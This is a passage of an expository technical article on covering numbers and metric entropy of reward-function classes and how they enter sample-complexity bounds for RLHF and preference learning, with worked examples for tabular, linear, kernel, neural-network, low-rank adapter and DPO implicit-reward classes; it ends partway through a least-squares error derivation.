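# Covering numbers of reward-function classes in sample-complexity bounds for preference learning

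## What is a covering number of a set of reward functions?

A covering number measures the size of a set of functions when differences below a chosen tolerance do not matter. For a set of candidate reward functions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. Many theorems about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of their answers, use its logarithm to determine how many judgements are enough.

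*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as using human feedback in place of a hand-written reward function. A developer usually uses the feedback to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to each answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Separating these stages also makes the theory easier, because fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and statisticians have long-standing tools for working out how much data that takes.

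### The learning problem

Theorists usually study RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks one action, observes feedback on it and then starts afresh with a new context. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt $x$ as the context and the whole response $a$ as the action. The language model is the policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each response a probability $\pi(a|x)$. An unknown true reward function $r^*(x,a)$, with values between 0 and $B$, measures how good each response is.

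Feedback can take the form of ratings, which the theory treats as noisy readings of $r^*(x,a)$. It can also take the form of comparisons, where a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To connect comparisons to rewards, most of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a_1)-r^*(x,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

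If two responses have true rewards of 0.82 and 0.47, people prefer the better one about 59% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and the learner cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt from comparisons. The learner fits ratings by least squares and comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

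A fitted reward is reliable only near the data behind it, and a policy that chases it without limit can end up, in an example from Zhao and colleagues, stuffing its answers with bold type and emoji. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the model as it stood before RLHF. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,r^*(x,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big].$$

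The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$ for the prompt $x$, which is the average of $\log(\pi(a|x)/\pi_0(a|x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(a|x)=\frac{\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta r^*(x,a)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. With the two responses above, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, the better one gets 59% at $\eta=1$ and 97% at $\eta=10$.

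To see why the formula is right, substitute it back into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x))\big].$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that makes the second term zero, which is $\pi^*$. The suboptimality gap, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, is how much lower a learned policy scores than the best one. It therefore equals the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\eta$. *PoEM* (2026) also uses this identity. In practice the learner does not know $r^*$, so it uses the fitted reward in the closed form instead, and any error in the fitted reward carries over to the policy.

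The sample complexity of the problem is the number of ratings or comparisons that are enough, or that any method needs, to bring the gap below a target with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Counting a finite set of candidates

Nobody can learn an arbitrary reward function from a realistic amount of data. If each response's reward were unrelated to the others, a learner would have to see every one. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that, without assumptions, the number of examples has to grow with the number of possible inputs. The learner is therefore restricted in advance to a reward class $R$, a set of candidate functions such as all those that one neural network can compute as its weights vary. The theorems usually assume realisability, meaning that the true reward $r^*$ belongs to $R$.

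How much data the learner needs now depends on how rich $R$ is, and when $R$ is finite, counting its members is enough. Take $n$ independent ratings $y_i$ of responses $a_i$ to prompts $x_i$, with ratings and predictions all between 0 and 1. For each candidate $r$, let

$$Z_i(r)=\big(r(x_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2-\big(r^*(x_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

which is how much worse $r$ predicts the $i$-th rating than the truth does. Rating noise averages out, so the mean of $Z_i(r)$ is exactly the mean squared error of $r$, written $E(r)$. The variance of $Z_i(r)$ is at most $4E(r)$. For one candidate fixed in advance, a concentration inequality (a bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its mean) then limits how flattering the data can be. Except with probability $\delta'$,

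$$E(r)\le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i(r)+\sqrt{\frac{8E(r)\log(1/\delta')}{n}}+\frac{2\log(1/\delta')}{3n}.$$

But the learner does not fix its candidate in advance. It picks $\hat r$ because $\hat r$ did well on these very data, and among enough bad candidates one will do well by luck. The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Setting $\delta'=\delta/|R|$ makes the inequality hold for every candidate at once, except with probability $\delta$. Least squares guarantees that $\hat r$ fits the data at least as well as $r^*$ does, since $r^*$ was available to choose, so the average of $Z_i(\hat r)$ is at most zero. Solving what remains for $E(\hat r)$ gives Foster and Rakhlin's bound:

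$$E(\hat r)\le\frac{28\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. That happens because the chance of a misleading fit falls exponentially as data accumulate, so a modest increase in $n$ pays for a large increase in the number of candidates. For a mean squared error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 9,200 ratings when $R$ has a thousand members and about 15,700 when it has a million. (The constant 28/3 is a convenience of the proof, and nobody should read these as estimates of real labelling budgets.)

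The $1/n$ rate comes from the variance bound, because candidates close to the truth also have little variance and so fewer samples are needed to detect small errors. For a general bounded loss, the error shrinks only like $\sqrt{\log|R|/n}$. Comparisons get the $1/n$ rate, as squared loss does. For maximum likelihood over a finite class, Foster and Rakhlin bound the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between fitted and true choice probabilities by $2\log(|R|/\delta)/n$.

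### From counting to covering

Reward classes used in practice are infinite. Even the class of rewards that multiply one feature of the response by one adjustable weight has a continuum of members, so $\log|R|$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that $R$ is finite. Foster and Rakhlin make the same assumption wherever they can to keep the presentation simple, and they mention covering numbers as one of the standard ways to handle infinite classes.

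The infinity is mostly an artefact of counting. Changing a weight by a billionth produces a new function, but not one that anybody needs to tell apart from the old one. A cover makes use of this. An $\varepsilon$-cover of $R$ is a finite set $C$ of functions such that every $r$ in $R$ has some $r'$ in $C$ with

$$\|r-r'\|_\infty=\sup_{x,a}|r(x,a)-r'(x,a)|\le\varepsilon.$$

The distance between two reward functions is the sup norm of their difference, which is their largest disagreement over all prompts and responses. An $\varepsilon$-cover is a set of functions such that every reward function in the class is within distance $\varepsilon$, the cover radius, of at least one of them. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover. A proof can apply the union bound to the $N(\varepsilon)$ functions in this cover and account separately for the error of up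 to $\varepsilon$ from replacing a reward function with the nearest one in the cover.

The smallest interesting example has one prompt and two responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. A reward function is then a pair of numbers, or a point in the unit square. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats any finite table of rewards the same way, as a point in a cube with one dimension per prompt–response pair. With a radius of 0.1, the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover one axis, since every number from 0 to 1 is within 0.1 of at least one of them. Pairing each value for the first response with each value for the second gives 5 × 5 = 25 functions, and every reward function is within 0.1 of one of them in both coordinates. The true rewards from earlier, (0.82, 0.47), round to (0.9, 0.5).

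Fewer than 25 functions cannot cover the set, because the functions within 0.1 of a given one fill at most a square of side 0.2, which has area 0.04, and it takes at least 25 such squares to cover an area of 1. So $N(0.1)=25$. Halving the radius to 0.05 requires 10 × 10 = 100 functions.

The logarithm of the covering number, $\log N(\varepsilon)$, is called the metric entropy, and it replaces $\log|R|$ in the sample bounds. In the example it is $\log 25\approx3.2$, and halving the radius raises it to about 4.6. With ten prompts instead of one, and still two responses to each, a reward function has 20 coordinates, and the cover at radius 0.1 needs $5^{20}$ functions, roughly 95 trillion. The metric entropy is then only about 32, ten times the value for one prompt.

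Comparisons require a somewhat smaller cover than this count suggests because they depend only on differences between rewards. With a single prompt and two responses, the difference is one number between −1 and 1. Rewards accurate to 0.1 give differences accurate to 0.2, and five values are enough to cover the range to that accuracy. RLHF papers such as Zhao and colleagues' still state their bounds with the covering number of the reward class itself. Those bounds remain valid, and using differences would remove one coordinate per prompt, which matters little when each prompt has many responses.

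Definitions differ over whether the functions in the cover must belong to $R$. Ji and colleagues require this, but Zhao and colleagues do not. The choice changes the radius by at most a factor of two, because replacing each function in a cover at radius $\varepsilon/2$ with a member of $R$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gives a cover at radius $\varepsilon$, by the triangle inequality.

$N(\varepsilon)$ can also be infinite. If $R$ contains every function from infinitely many prompts to $[0,1]$, it contains infinitely many functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Any two of these differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite cover exists at any radius below one half. Papers that leave the class unspecified have to assume that $N(\varepsilon)$ is finite, as *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) does for the reward class in its analysis of imitation learning.

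### Packing numbers

Exhibiting a cover shows that $N(\varepsilon)$ is no larger than some number. Showing that it is no smaller usually takes a packing, a set of functions in $R$ that all lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart from one another. The packing number $M(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the largest such set, and the two numbers bracket each other:

$$M(2\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon)\le M(\varepsilon).$$

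Both inequalities have short proofs, given for instance in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. The right-hand one holds because a largest packing at distance $\varepsilon$ is also an $\varepsilon$-cover. If some function in $R$ were more than $\varepsilon$ from every member of the packing, adding it would give a larger packing. For the left-hand one, two functions in a packing at distance $2\varepsilon$ cannot both be within $\varepsilon$ of the same function in an $\varepsilon$-cover, because they would then be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The cover must therefore contain a different function for each member of the packing.

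In the two-response example, the 25 points whose coordinates are each 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 are all more than 0.2 apart in the sup norm. This gives a second proof that a cover of radius 0.1 needs at least 25 members. Here $M(0.2)=25$ and $M(0.1)=100$.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Andrey Kolmogorov defined the entropy of a set using covering numbers in 1956, borrowing from information theory to study whether functions of three or more variables can be built from functions of fewer. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) treated the idea at length in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. Learning theorists later used covers to extend union-bound arguments to continuous families of functions, and textbooks such as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) now teach this use. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) brought covers to preference learning with general function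 classes in *Human-in-the-loop*, where they covered a class of preference functions. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) followed for fixed datasets in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using the closely related bracketing numbers.

Kolmogorov used base-2 logarithms, so the logarithm of the covering number is measured in bits. Identifying one of 25 functions takes $\log_2 25\approx4.6$ bits, so it takes at least five yes-or-no answers to distinguish all 25. RLHF papers generally use natural logarithms, which changes the value by a constant factor.

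### Why the largest difference

The maximum disagreement between two reward functions is a safer distance for a cover than the average disagreement over the training data, because training changes the policy, and with it the responses on which the reward has to be accurate. Suppose that in the two-response example the reference policy produces the second response once in a thousand times. The reward functions (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) then have a root-mean-square difference of only about 0.03 on data from that policy, so a cover of radius 0.1 in that distance could treat them as the same. But a policy that always gives the second response has an average reward of 0 under one function and 1 under the other.

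The sup norm excludes such cases. If two reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their averages under any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so replacing one function with the other also changes the full objective by at most $\varepsilon$, which *PoEM* uses in its guarantee. The difference between the rewards of two responses changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and $\sigma$ has slope at most one quarter, so each Bradley–Terry probability changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

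The sup-norm covering number does not depend on which policy collected the data or which policy comes out of training, which helps when a proof has to handle several policies at once. The learner still has to estimate the reward on responses that the data-collecting policy rarely gives, and theorems account for that separately with a coverage coefficient. Every sup-norm cover is also a cover of the same radius in any averaged distance, but the converse fails, so $N(\varepsilon)$ is at least as large in the sup norm and far larger for some classes.

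## How large are the covering numbers of common reward classes?

For tables and linear functions, the metric entropy is roughly the number of parameters times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It can grow much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks for classes of smooth functions, and for neural networks the estimate depends a good deal on the counting method. The bounds below use the sup norm unless another distance is named.

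### Tables of rewards

A tabular class has a separate reward between 0 and 1 for each combination of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. The grid and the packing from the two-response example carry over, with $\lceil 1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$ values on each of the $SA$ axes (the brackets mean rounding up). Therefore

$$\log N(\varepsilon)=SA\,\log\left\lceil\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil .$$

With $S = 100$ prompts, $A = 10$ responses to each and a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the log covering number is $1000\log 50$, or about 3,900. Ji and colleagues give only the order of growth, $SA\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is enough for comparing rates.

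Published bounds often have looser constants. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses the bracketing number, the number of pairs of close lower and upper functions needed to enclose every member of the class. Shifting each function in a cover of radius $\varepsilon/2$ down and up by $\varepsilon/2$ gives such pairs with width $\varepsilon$. The paper's bound for a table is $(3/\varepsilon)^{SA}$, whose logarithm is about 5,700 in the example, compared with 4,600 for the exact cube count at radius 0.005.

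The same paper also includes results for rewards that add up over $H$ steps, as when people judge a conversation by the sum of its turns. Errors of at most $\varepsilon/H$ at each step add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so combining an $\varepsilon/H$-cover for each step gives an $\varepsilon$-cover of the total reward. If every step has its own table, the metric entropy is at most $HSA\log\lceil H/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$. With the numbers above and $H=5$, this bound is about 27,600, seven times the value for one step.

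Tabular reward classes, which assign a separate parameter to each response, are impractical for free text because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Useful reward classes therefore share parameters across responses.

### Linear rewards

A linear reward is $r_\theta(x,a)=\theta\cdot\varphi(x,a)$, where $\varphi(x,a)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. Suppose both have Euclidean length at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

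$$|r_\theta(x,a)-r_{\theta'}(x,a)|\le\|\theta-\theta'\|_2$$

for every prompt and response. Covering the unit ball of weights in Euclidean distance therefore covers the rewards in the sup norm.

A comparison of volumes gives the size of that cover. Take a largest possible set of points in the unit ball that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. This packing is also an $\varepsilon$-cover. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around its points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $1+\varepsilon/2$. Volume in $d$ dimensions scales with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the number of points is at most

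$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^d=\left(1+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^d,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log N(\varepsilon)\le d\log\left(1+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

If the weights can have length up to $\rho$, the 2 becomes $2\rho$, as in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022).

In practice, developers sometimes build a reward model by freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer on its internal features. With 4,096 features and a radius of 0.001, the upper bound on the metric entropy is $4096\log 2001$, or about 31,000. This bound is nearly tight if the features point in every direction at full length. The sup norm then equals the Euclidean distance between weights, and a volume comparison shows that a cover needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ functions, so the metric entropy is at least 28,000. Real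 features may be less varied. If they all lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, 500 replaces 4,096 in the upper bound.

The assumed length of the weight vector affects the bound less than the number of weights does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* allows a length of $\sqrt d$, here 64 instead of 1, which raises the bound from 31,000 to 48,000. Zhan and colleagues prove that a bound for the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities produced by linear rewards also grows as $d$ times a logarithm. They use bracketing numbers to measure size, and note that these have the same order as covering numbers when there are only two possible outcomes.

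### Smooth functions

A reward might instead be any sufficiently smooth function of $d$ input features, each between 0 and 1. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward belongs to a Hölder class with smoothness $\beta$. Roughly, $\beta$ is the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed bound, and it can be fractional. When $\beta=1$, the function only needs to have limited slope.

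Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov worked out the metric entropy of such classes, which grows like

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\asymp \varepsilon^{-p},\qquad p=\frac{d}{\beta},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constants that depend on $d$ and $\beta$. For the upper bound, cut the input cube into cells of side $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. On one cell, a Taylor polynomial matches the function to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$. The polynomial on a neighbouring cell is nearly determined by the one before, so each new cell multiplies the number of candidates by a constant, and there are about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ cells. For the lower bound, put a smooth bump of height proportional to $\varepsilon$ on every cell, pointing either up or down. Each pattern of ups and downs is a different function in the class, and any two of them differ by twice the bump height somewhere.

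With 10 features and $\beta=2$, the exponent is 5, so halving the radius multiplies the metric entropy by 32. For the linear head, halving the radius adds only about 2,800 to the metric entropy. A bound on the slope alone barely restricts a function of 4,096 features, because the exponent is then 4,096.

### Kernel spaces

Kernel methods allow infinitely many features but limit their weights. A kernel is a similarity function on prompt–response pairs that generates a space of functions with a norm. The reward class is the ball of functions in this space with norm at most $\rho$. The kernel's eigenvalues $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ determine how much each successive direction in the space can contribute to a function of a given norm.

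*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses sup-norm bounds for three patterns of eigenvalue decay. The table leaves out constants.

| Eigenvalues | Metric entropy at most of order |
|---|---|
| Only the first $\mu$ are nonzero | $\mu\log(\rho/\varepsilon)$ |
| $\sigma_j$ falls like $e^{-c j^{\mu}}$ | $[\log(\rho/\varepsilon)]^{1+1/\mu}$ |
| $\sigma_j$ falls like $j^{-\mu}$, with $\mu>1$ | $(\rho/\varepsilon)^{2/(\mu-1)}\log(\rho/\varepsilon)$ |

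The last line is for eigenfunctions that stay within a common bound. If they can grow as $j$ increases, the exponent is larger.

All three bounds follow from truncation. Keep the first $k$ directions, with $k$ large enough that the rest cannot change any reward by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and cover what remains as a $k$-dimensional linear class. That costs about $k\log(\rho/\varepsilon)$. Under polynomial decay, the neglected directions contribute at most a multiple of

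$$\rho\Big(\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j\Big)^{1/2}\approx\rho\,k^{-(\mu-1)/2},$$

so $k$ has to be about $(\rho/\varepsilon)^{2/(\mu-1)}$. Under exponential decay a power of $\log(\rho/\varepsilon)$ is enough, and the class behaves almost like a linear one. For polynomial decay with $\mu=5$, cutting the radius by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by about 3, apart from the logarithm. With $\mu=2$ it multiplies the bound by 100.

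### Neural networks: counting weights

The argument for linear rewards extends to any class whose members change in a controlled way when their parameters change. Li, Yang and Wang state this as a general lemma, in which a cover of the parameters bounds the bracketing number of the functions. Suppose a network has $m$ weights, each between −1 and 1, and that moving every weight by at most $t$ changes the reward by at most $\Lambda t$. A grid with $\lceil\Lambda/\varepsilon\rceil$ values for each weight then gives

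$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le m\log\left\lceil\frac{\Lambda}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil .$$

The difficulty is the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. In a layer of width $w$ with weights up to 1, a small error in every input can grow by a factor of $w$, so an error that passes through $L$ layers can grow by $w^L$. Luo and colleagues use a bound by Shen for fully connected networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero):

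$$N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{\big(2^{L+5}(L+1)\,w^{L}/\varepsilon\big)^m}{(w!)^L}.$$

The denominator comes from symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a cover does not need to include every ordering.

A network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 30,401 weights. At a radius of 0.01, the metric entropy is at most about 770,000, or 25 per weight. Accounting for symmetry lowers this bound by only 1,100. Luo and colleagues also use a separate network for each action, so the networks' metric entropies add up. For text, where the number of possible responses is enormous, a single network that takes the response as an input avoids adding a term for each response.

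Depth makes the bound much larger. Shen's formula does not apply directly to transformers, the architecture of current language models, but it indicates the scale. With 7 billion weights, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a radius of 0.001, it bounds the log covering number by about 302 per weight, or $2.1\times10^{12}$ in total. Most of the 302 is $32\log 4096$, the logarithm of the worst-case growth of an error through the layers, and only 7 comes from the radius.

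Counting the possible weight settings gives a bound 27 times smaller than the one from the Lipschitz constant. A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so the class is finite and the natural logarithm of its size is at most 11.1 per weight, or $7.8\times10^{10}$ in total. A finite class covers itself at any radius, so this also bounds the metric entropy.

### Neural networks: measuring weights

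Another family of bounds depends mainly on how large the weights are, and only weakly on how many there are. The idea is easiest to see for a linear reward with features between −1 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Such a weight vector is an average of vectors that each put weight 1 or −1 on a single feature. Draw $k$ of these at random, with probabilities given by the average, and take their mean. The expected squared error in the reward is at most $1/k$ on any response, so at least one draw has a mean squared error of at most $1/k$ over the data. There are at most $(2d)^k$ possible draws. Setting $k=\lceil1/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ gives

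$$\log N_2(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\log(2d),$$

where the subscript 2 marks a different distance, the root-mean-square difference over a fixed data distribution.

For 4,096 features and a radius of 0.1, this bound is about 900, while the volume argument gives 12,500. At a radius of 0.001, this bound is larger, at about 9 million compared with 31,000 from the volume argument. The smaller value at radius 0.1 also depends on the change of distance. If the features can take every combination of values between −1 and 1, the sup-norm distance between two rewards is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, and the sup-norm metric entropy at radius 0.1 is at least $4096\log 10$, about 9,400.

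Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) apply this kind of argument layer by layer in *Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. For inputs of length at most 1 and ReLU activations, their bound in root-mean-square distance is

$$\log N_2(\varepsilon)\le\frac{\log(2w^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i^2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch a vector, and $b_i$ measures how far the layer's weights are from reference values fixed before seeing the data. These can be the pretrained weights, in which case light fine-tuning keeps $b_i$ small. The product is harder to keep small. It equals $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, if each of 32 layers can double the length of a vector.

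Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) prove norm-based bounds for transformers in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. These bounds also grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and only logarithmically with the length of the text. The distance between two functions is their largest difference over the sampled inputs. Neither result bounds the difference on responses outside the data, so neither can directly replace the sup-norm covering number in a theorem like that of Zhao and colleagues.

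### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune a model by training low-rank adapters, small additions to weight matrices that otherwise stay frozen. An adapter replaces a matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $k$ columns each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $k=8$, $U$ and $V$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The parameter-counting bound depends on the trainable numbers alone. The product $UV^\top$ changes by at most

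$$\|UV^\top-U'V'^\top\|\le\|U-U'\|\,\|V\|+\|U'\|\,\|V-V'\|,$$

so if the factors have bounded norms, covering each of them covers the product. A model with adapters on two such matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million trainable numbers. In 16-bit storage the logarithm of the number of possible reward models is then at most 47 million, about 1,700 times smaller than for training all 7 billion weights.

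Training only the adapters reduces the number of parameters, but the Lipschitz constant may stay large because a change in an early adapter still passes through every later layer, frozen or not. Counting only the adapters is also valid only if the frozen weights were fixed independently of the preference data. If a developer first trained the whole model on the same comparisons and then froze it, the learner would in effect have chosen from the larger class.

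### Implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the closed form for the best policy gives

$$r^*(x,a)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}+\frac1\eta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO can therefore use

$$r_\pi(x,a)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$$

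as the reward that belongs to a policy $\pi$, and the reward class contains one such function for every policy the model can represent.

The reference policy $\pi_0$ does not affect the size of this class. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) points this out for distillation, in which a student language model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. Subtracting one log-ratio from another cancels $\pi_0$, so the log-ratios and the log-policies have the same sup-norm covering numbers. The implicit rewards are the log-ratios multiplied by $1/\eta$, so covering them to within $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to covering the log-policies to within $\eta\varepsilon$.

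This covering number applies to the log-probabilities of single tokens, given the preceding text. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so a radius of $\varepsilon$ for responses of up to 500 tokens requires a radius of $\varepsilon/500$ for each token. In a parameter-counting bound, this adds $\log 500$, about 6.2, to the log covering number for each weight.

An explicit reward class also produces a policy class, through the formula $\pi_r\propto\pi_0e^{\eta r}$ that Zhao and colleagues use. Suppose $r'$ is the function in an $\varepsilon$-cover nearest to $r$. Replacing $r$ by $r'$ multiplies each $e^{\eta r(x,a)}$ by a factor between $e^{-\eta\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\eta\varepsilon}$, and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ changes by a factor in the same range. Together,

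$$\big|\log\pi_r(a|x)-\log\pi_{r'}(a|x)\big|\le2\eta\varepsilon.$$

The policies built from the reward cover therefore form a cover of the log-policies with radius $2\eta\varepsilon$ and at most $N(\varepsilon)$ members. At $\eta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this cover approximates each probability to within a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Dividing by $\eta$ gives a cover of the implicit rewards with radius $2\varepsilon$, also with at most $N(\varepsilon)$ members. If the explicit rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the implicit ones lie between $-B$ and $B$.

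That argument assumes bounded rewards. If the policy class is unrestricted, the covering number can be infinite even with one prompt and two responses. Let $\pi_0$ give each response probability one half, and let the policy give the first response any probability $q$ between 0 and 1. The implicit reward of the first response is $\frac1\eta\log(2q)$, which tends to $-\infty$ as $q$ approaches 0. For any radius $\varepsilon$, the policies with $q=e^{-3\eta\varepsilon},\,e^{-6\eta\varepsilon},\,e^{-9\eta\varepsilon}$ and so on have implicit rewards at least $3\varepsilon$ apart. No function can be within $\varepsilon$ of two of them, so no finite cover exists at any radius, even though the class has only one parameter.

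The covering number in this example is infinite because distance is measured between rewards. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first response always lies between 0 and 1, and five values cover that range to within 0.1. Bracketing the choice probabilities, as Zhan and colleagues do, therefore gives a finite bracketing number here. But $\sigma$ is nearly flat when one response is strongly preferred, so two policies can give almost the same choice probabilities while their implicit rewards are far apart. A guarantee on the rewards therefore needs a further restriction.

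Li and colleagues assume that the log-ratios lie in $[-B,B]$ and that the class has a finite cover, which boundedness alone does not ensure when there are infinitely many prompts. One way to satisfy both assumptions is to use a finite number of weights, keep them within fixed limits, and require the log-probabilities to be bounded and Lipschitz in the weights. The parameter-counting bound then applies to the log-policies, with a Lipschitz constant that accounts for the step from scores to probabilities.

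## How does a cover give an error bound for a learned reward?

Zhao and colleagues derive an error bound for ratings with explicit constants. They apply a union bound over the functions in a cover, then account for the distance between each function in the class and its nearest neighbour in the cover. The cover's radius $\varepsilon_c$ is a free parameter of the proof. A bound for comparisons also requires converting choice probabilities back to rewards, which can multiply the bound by a factor exponential in the reward range $B$.

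### Ratings in two batches

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm first collects $m$ ratings of responses from the reference policy $\pi_0$. It fits a reward function to them by least squares and uses the closed form from earlier to turn it into an intermediate policy $\pi_1$. It then collects $n$ ratings of responses from $\pi_1$ and fits the final reward $\hat r$ to all $m+n$ ratings. The aim is to bound the mean squared error of $\hat r$ on new responses from $\pi_1$.

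Suppose two reward functions nearly agree on $n$ responses sampled from $\pi_1$. They might still disagree on the responses that the sample missed. To limit this, fix two functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the cover, and let $G$ be the mean of $(r_1-r_2)^2$ under $\pi_1$ and $\hat G$ its average over the sample. Bernstein's inequality is a concentration inequality that gives a tighter limit when the variance is small. Here each squared difference is between 0 and $B^2$, so its variance is at most $B^2G$. Except with probability $\delta'$,

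$$|G-\hat G|\le\sqrt{\frac{2B^2G\log(2/\delta')}{n}}+\frac{2B^2\log(2/\delta')}{3n}.$$

As with a finite class, the inequality has to hold for all candidates at once, which here means every pair in the cover. There are at most $N(\varepsilon_c)^2$ pairs, and the union bound sets $\delta'=\delta/N(\varepsilon_c)^2$. Working with pairs instead of single functions only doubles the logarithm. With $\Lambda_\delta=\log(2N(\varepsilon_c)/\delta)$,

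$$G\le\hat G+2B\sqrt{\frac{G\,\Lambda_\delta}{n}}+\frac{4B^2\Lambda_\delta}{3n}.$$

$G$ is on both sides. A small lemma about quadratics deals with that: if $x^2\le a+bx$ for nonnegative $a$ and $b$, then $x^2\le2a+2b^2$. Taking $x=\sqrt G$ gives

$$G\le2\hat G+\frac{32B^2\Lambda_\delta}{3n}.$$

This covers pairs in the cover. For any other pair in $R$, moving both functions to their nearest neighbours changes their difference by at most $2\varepsilon_c$, and the square of the difference by at most $4\varepsilon_cB$. The change affects $G$ once and $\hat G$ twice, for a total of at most $12\varepsilon_cB$. (The paper prints 10.)

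A sup-norm cover has the same radius under every policy, so it does not matter here that $\pi_1$ depends on the first batch of ratings.

### How well least squares fits

It remains to show that $\hat r$ is close to $r^*$ on the rated responses. Write each rating as $y_i=r^*(x_i,a_i)+\xi_i$, where the noise $\xi_i$ averages zero. Since $\hat r$ fits the ratings at least as well as $r^*$ does, expanding the squares gives

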